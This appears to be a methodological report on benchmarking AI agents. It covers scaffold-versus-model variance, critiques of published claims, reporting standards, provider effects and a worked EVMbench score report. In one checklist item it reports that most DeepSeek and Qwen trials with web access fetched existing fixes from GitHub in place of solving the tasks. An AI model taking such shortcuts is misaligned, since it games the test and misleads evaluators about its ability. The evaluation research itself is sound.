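An evaluator comparing models should run all of them in the same scaffold. This locked-scaffold comparison is the cheapest design, but its ranking may not hold in another scaffold. *MedicalHarness* (Wang, Zhao and Ding, 2026) tested five open-weight models in five scaffolds on 107 medical tasks. On the 24 tasks that required a web browser, Google's Gemma4-26B-A4B scored 11% in Codex and OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B scored zero. The ranking reversed in Claude Code, where GPT-OSS-120B scored 26% and Gemma4-26B-A4B scored 10%. GPT-OSS-120B used only about 0.1 million tokens per attempt in Codex, compared with 4.1 million in Claude Code, so it probably stopped early in Codex.

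To find the most a model can do, the evaluator should use the best scaffold for that model. This means trying several scaffolds, which takes time and money, and giving every model the same amount of tuning. Choosing the scaffold with the highest score also tends to overstate performance, because part of that score may be luck. Suppose five scaffolds are equally good and scores from identical runs vary with a standard deviation of 2 points. The best of five runs, one per scaffold, will then exceed the true score by about 2.3 points on average. The evaluator can avoid this bias by choosing the scaffold on one set of tasks and reporting a new run on another.

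To separate the effects of model and scaffold, an evaluator needs to run every model in every scaffold, which is called a factorial comparison. Wang and colleagues' medical study ran each pairing three times, for a total of 8,025 attempts, compared with 1,605 for a single scaffold. Smaller comparisons can be cheap. Zhang and colleagues spent about $216 on three models and three scaffolds. The design fails if some models don't run properly in some scaffolds, as Peng and colleagues found with OpenCode.

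A factorial comparison of finished products also can't show which part of a scaffold helped. To test this, Wang and colleagues built a simple scaffold in which they could switch off one mechanism at a time. When they switched off summaries of old messages, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B's score on the browser tasks fell by 39 points, because the history overflowed the input limit in 67 of 72 attempts. The same change made no clear difference to its score on clinical calculations.

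### Splitting the variance of four EVMbench scores

The re-test of EVMbench includes a small factorial comparison of two Claude models, each run in both Claude Code and OpenCode. The table gives their detection rates in percent.

| | Claude Code | OpenCode | Model's average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 30.8 | 35.8 | 33.3 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 26.7 | 29.2 | 27.95 |
| Scaffold's average | 28.75 | 32.5 | 30.625 |

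The total variance is the average squared distance of the four scores from the overall average of 30.625, which comes to 11.1. It splits into three parts:

- Each model's average is 2.675 points from the overall average. Squaring this gives 7.2, the model's part.
- Each scaffold's average is 1.875 points from the overall average, which gives 3.5 for the scaffold.
- If the two effects simply added up, Opus 4.5 in Claude Code would score 30.625 + 2.675 − 1.875 = 31.425. It actually scored 30.8, a miss of 0.625. The other three scores miss by the same amount, so the interaction's part is 0.4.

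The model therefore accounts for about 65% of the variance, the scaffold for 32%, and their interaction for a little over 3%. The interaction arises because OpenCode's lead was 5 points with Opus 4.5 but 2.5 with Sonnet 4.5.

These shares are calculated from four published scores, each of which includes some random noise. Peng and colleagues ran most configurations only once, so we can't tell how much. Suppose identical runs have a standard deviation of 2 points, roughly what Gao and colleagues' three runs of GPT-5.5 with skills showed. Noise can make the models or the scaffolds look different, or make the scores differ from the additive prediction. On average, it adds a quarter of its variance (2² / 4 = 1.0) to each of these three parts.

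The interaction's 0.4 is less than that, so these scores give no evidence of an interaction. Noise alone would produce a scaffold part of 3.5 or more about 6% of the time, and a model part of 7.2 or more less than 1% of the time. So the evidence for a model effect is fairly convincing, but the evidence for a scaffold effect is only suggestive, even before allowing for timeouts and the choice of tasks.

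Repeated runs make it possible to measure the noise. Wang and colleagues write each score in their medical study as

y = μ + α + β + γ + ε

Here μ is the overall average, α the model's effect, β the scaffold's effect, γ their interaction, and ε the difference between one run and the average for its model and scaffold. Averaged over four kinds of task, the model accounted for 58% of the variance, the scaffold for 12%, their interaction for 12%, and differences between runs for 18%.

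The first three shares still include some noise, because averaging three runs doesn't remove all of the luck. The variation between runs has 50 degrees of freedom (independent comparisons) and the interaction has 16, so we would expect noise to add about 18 × 16/50, or 6 percentage points, to the interaction's share, about half of the reported 12%.

### Whether scaffolds matter more than models

In May 2026, Zhang and colleagues claimed that scaffolds often matter more than models when leading models of comparable ability work on long tasks. To test this, they compare the variance of one model's scores across scaffolds (HV) with the variance of different models' scores in one scaffold (MV). They claim that average HV is often at least as large as average MV.

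Their theoretical argument is that a model has only the information the scaffold gives it, including any record of earlier steps. On this view, a better model makes fewer mistakes, but the scaffold determines what happens after a mistake. This seems too strong, since a capable model can respond to a failed command by trying something else, even in a very simple scaffold.

Their own experiment, described earlier, tested three versions of a scaffold on 100 SWE-bench Verified tasks. They chose GPT-5.4, Kimi K2.6 and GLM-5.1 because the models had nearly equal scores on a public coding leaderboard (44.6 to 45.4), and they limited each attempt to 50 steps. Changing the scaffold moved scores by 8.5 to 13 points, while changing the model within a scaffold moved them by 2.5 to 5. Average HV was 18.5 and average MV was 2.4, a ratio of 7.8. Splitting the variance as above attributes 88% to the scaffold,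 9% to the interaction and 3% to the model.

The order of two models reversed in six of nine comparisons between scaffolds. Three of those reversals depend on a lead of half a percentage point, which is one trial out of 200.

The ratio of 7.8 depends heavily on the choice of models, because choosing models with nearly equal scores makes MV small. If the experiment had included a fourth model that scored 20 points below the others' average in every scaffold, the ratio would have fallen to about 0.2.

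The ratio also depends on which scaffolds are compared. Zhang and colleagues made the first of their three scaffolds deliberately minimal, and without it the ratio drops to 3.3. All three may have been weak. Liu and Han tested the small model Qwen3.6-35B-A3B on nearly all of SWE-bench Verified in mini-SWE-agent, which is also minimal, and it solved about 67% of the tasks. GPT-5.4 reached only 63.5% in Zhang and colleagues' full scaffold. The step limit and a cap of 4,096 tokens per reply may have lowered the scores in Zhang and colleagues' scaffolds.

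The two runs of each pairing in Zhang and colleagues' data agree surprisingly well, with scores that never differ by more than one task out of 100. When Liu and Han reran DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, 6 to 8% of tasks changed between pass and fail. At that rate, scores from two runs on 100 tasks would typically differ by two or three tasks, and the chance that all nine pairs of runs would differ by at most one task is less than one in a thousand. Zhang and colleagues don't explain the close agreement, so their runs may understate the usual noise.

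Much of Zhang and colleagues' other evidence compares score ranges from selected scaffolds. Grok 4 scored 58.6% in SWE-agent and between 72% and 75% in its developer's own scaffold, and an automated search for better scaffolds raised GPT-5.4 from 69.7% to 77.0% on Terminal-Bench 2. People tend to publish such comparisons when the gain is large. Comparing these unusually large gains with the narrow spread among a few leading models exaggerates the relative effect of scaffolds, especially since choosing only leading models makes that spread narrow. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that this public evidence is observational.

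The range of scores also grows with the number of models or scaffolds tested. Liu and Han cite the benchmark Agents' Last Exam, on which five scaffolds spanned 4.9 points with one model and twelve models spanned 16.8 points in one scaffold. If scores varied equally across models and scaffolds, the range for twelve models would be about 1.4 times the range for five scaffolds. It was 3.4 times as large, so the choice of model probably mattered more than the choice of scaffold on that benchmark.

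The table compares HV/MV ratios across experiments. The ratios for Zhang and colleagues' two better scaffolds, the EVMbench re-test, and Liu and Han are calculated from published scores.

| Experiment | Models | Scaffolds | HV/MV |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues | 3, nearly equal | 3 | 7.8 |
| The same, without the minimal scaffold | 3, nearly equal | 2 | 3.3 |
| *MedicalHarness*, searching patient histories | 3 | 5 | 1.45 |
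| The same tasks | 5 | 5 | 0.64 |
| EVMbench re-test | 2 | 2 | 0.5 |
| Liu and Han, 45 hard tasks | 4, mid-ranked | 3 | 0.4 |
| *MedicalHarness*, clinical calculations | 5 | 5 | 0.18 |

Adding two models to the patient-history comparison changed which factor mattered more. Wang and colleagues also prove that average HV exceeds average MV only when the scaffold alone contributes more variance than the model alone, because the interaction between them adds equally to both averages.

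The four models from Liu and Han had fairly close averages, between 43% and 53%, and ran in finished products rather than experimental scaffolds. Their ratio of 0.4 is evidence against a general version of the claim. It doesn't refute the claim as stated, because these were not the leading models and noise makes up a good part of both variances.

*Agent Evaluation Reliability* found that HAL's data do not show either models or scaffolds to be the larger source of variance. *Safety Under Scaffolding* (2026), which analyses 60,112 results from safety tests, found that the scaffold's effect varied with the benchmark, and that this interaction was about three times as large as the scaffold's average effect.

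The claim is therefore reasonable for someone choosing between nearly equal models who might otherwise use a poor scaffold. The model probably matters more for someone choosing from a wide range of models and a few good scaffolds. Zhang and colleagues concede that the field has no independent test of when models are "comparable" and no standard way to measure how different two scaffolds are. Without these, a general ratio has little meaning.

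### Proposals for shared standards

Zhu and colleagues want the field to adopt one evaluation framework. It would standardize how the program calls the model, stores the history, reads tool calls and resets the environment. Each benchmark would keep its own instructions, tools and subject matter. They suggest smolagents, an open-source scaffold, as a starting point. Besides success rates, they would report the steps, tokens and time used, without combining them into one score.

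A fixed standard would soon become outdated, so one proposal is to release numbered versions and discuss every change publicly. Evaluators would label each score with the version of the standard they used and not compare scores across versions. MLPerf, a set of tests for computer hardware, already works this way.

The main objection is that any single scaffold favours some models. Zhu and colleagues accept that commercial scaffolds do, since a company designs its scaffold around its own models. They believe a neutral scaffold avoids the problem, but a scaffold from a neutral source can still favour some models. Liu and Han cite a study in which models trained on one scaffold's transcripts lost up to 29 points when run in another. A neutral scaffold could penalise such models even if they work well in the products customers use.

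Zhu and colleagues also allow custom scaffolds that follow the same rules for calling the model, handling tools and storing history, and they consider the resulting scores directly comparable. This seems optimistic, because two such scaffolds could still differ in their instructions or in how often they retry.

Zhang and colleagues would rather have evaluators disclose their scaffolds than all use the same one. Their "Harness Card" has seven headings: execution, tools, context, scheduling, logging, verification and permissions. Under the context heading, for instance, an evaluator would state the limit on history and how the scaffold shortens it. Readers can see from the cards that two scaffolds differ, but not how much the difference changed the score. A company could also disclose everything and still choose a scaffold that makes a rival's model score poorly.

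A practical compromise is to run every model in two or three fixed scaffolds and publish each result separately. This takes two or three times as many runs as a comparison with one fixed scaffold, but it shows whether the ranking depends on the scaffold.

### A reporting checklist

Current practice falls well short of these proposals. *What Twelve LLM Agent Benchmark Papers Disclose About Themselves* (2026) scored eight papers that introduce agent benchmarks. None reported the cost of running the models, and none fully described the scaffold and its environment. A report should cover at least the following:

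- **Task IDs and benchmark version.** Other evaluators need these to run or rescore the same tasks. *Agentic World Modeling* (2026) asks for commit hashes, codes that identify one exact state of a set of files.
- **Excluded tasks, with reasons.** Readers can then calculate how far the exclusions could have moved the score.
- **Treatment of failed runs.** Liu and Han count a run that reaches a time or length limit as an ordinary result, usually a failure, but leave out runs lost to infrastructure faults. Reports should count each kind separately. In Wang and colleagues' medical study, scaffolds usually differed much more in how often the agent gave an answer than in scores on the questions that every scaffold answered.
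- **Scaffold version and changed settings.** Popular scaffolds release more than two versions a day, according to a study that Liu and Han cite. It found that 35 releases of one scaffold nearly doubled token use without a significant gain in score.
- **Model version, provider and dates.** A provider can change or limit a model without changing its name.
- **Reasoning effort.** The same model can produce different scores and costs at different settings.
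- **Budgets and amounts used.** A score under a limit on time, steps, tokens or money may say little about a larger budget. Vats and Golev also recommend reporting tokens and waiting time, since these affect users directly.
- **Hints, nudges and internet access.** Outside help can replace the ability under test. In Liu and Han's early runs with web access, 71% of the DeepSeek and Qwen trials fetched the existing fix from GitHub, so they discarded those runs.
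- **Number of trials and how the score combines them.** In *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks*, an identical rerun on 15 tasks moved a score from 73% to 87%. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for chemical and biological safety tests, also asks whether the published score is the highest one obtained. For security agents, Abdelnabi and colleagues want the worst result and the spread as well as the average.
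- **Results for every task and trial.** These allow paired comparisons, rescoring after a correction, and checks for leaked answers.
- **An interval, and what it covers.** An interval for repeated runs on fixed tasks is narrower than one that also allows for the choice of tasks.

Human intervention should also be reported separately. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) recommends that evaluators report how often people intervened, because an agent that needs regular help is less useful than one that works alone.

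### Why the provider needs its own entry

Epoch AI compared hosting providers on GPQA-Diamond, a set of 198 difficult science questions, running each model four times per provider. The choice of provider affected every model's score, though by different amounts. Many of the errors came from rate limits, and some providers cut replies off before the advertised length limit. These problems were more common with the newer model GLM-4.6 than with established models such as Qwen3, which is a difficulty for evaluators because they most want to test new models.

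When Epoch AI accessed GPT-OSS through OpenRouter, Amazon's hosting service did not receive the reasoning effort setting, and the model performed the same at all three levels. Peng and colleagues also used OpenRouter and found no consistent effect of reasoning effort on GPT-5.3-Codex. There is no evidence that their test had the same fault, but token counts at each effort level would help rule it out.

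The programming interface can affect a model's score even when the model's own developer hosts it. According to Epoch AI, OpenAI reports gains of up to 3% on SWE-bench Verified from its newer interface, and MiniMax reports a 23-point difference on a customer-service benchmark between its own interface and the standard one. Evaluators can check a provider by first reproducing a known score, but this takes time and requires a trustworthy score to compare against.

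### One security score reported in full

In Peng and colleagues' re-test of EVMbench, the best agent detected 47.5% of vulnerabilities. The table expands this headline result into a full report, using the re-test and, for the disputed items, OpenZeppelin's review.

| Item | What is known | Not disclosed |
|---|---|---|
| Result | 57 of 120 known vulnerabilities (47.5%), with no penalty for false reports | Number of false reports |
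| Tasks | EVMbench Detect, 120-item version, 40 projects | An exact version identifier |
| Exclusions | None, although OpenZeppelin disputes four items | – |
| Failed runs | None, as the agent completed all 40 projects | – |
| Scaffold | Claude Code 2.1.32 | Any changes to its default settings |
| Model and provider | Claude Opus 4.6 through OpenRouter, 28 February to 8 March 2026 | Exact model snapshot and the host behind OpenRouter |
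| Reasoning effort | – | Setting used for this model |
| Budget | A time limit applied | Its length, tokens used and cost |
| Outside help | No hints and no internet access | – |
| Trials | Most configurations ran once | Whether this one did |
| Grading | GPT-5 judged each vulnerability | Agreement with human auditors on real agent reports |
| Per-task results | Peng and colleagues released their data | – |
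| Interval | 39% to 56%, calculated here for independent vulnerabilities | An interval from Peng and colleagues |

If results within a project have a correlation of 0.3, the interval widens to about 37% to 59%. The interval also doesn't account for answers the model may have seen in training.

A news report has no room for the table, but it could still say that Claude Opus 4.6, running in Claude Code, found 57 of 120 known flaws in a test that did not penalise false alarms.
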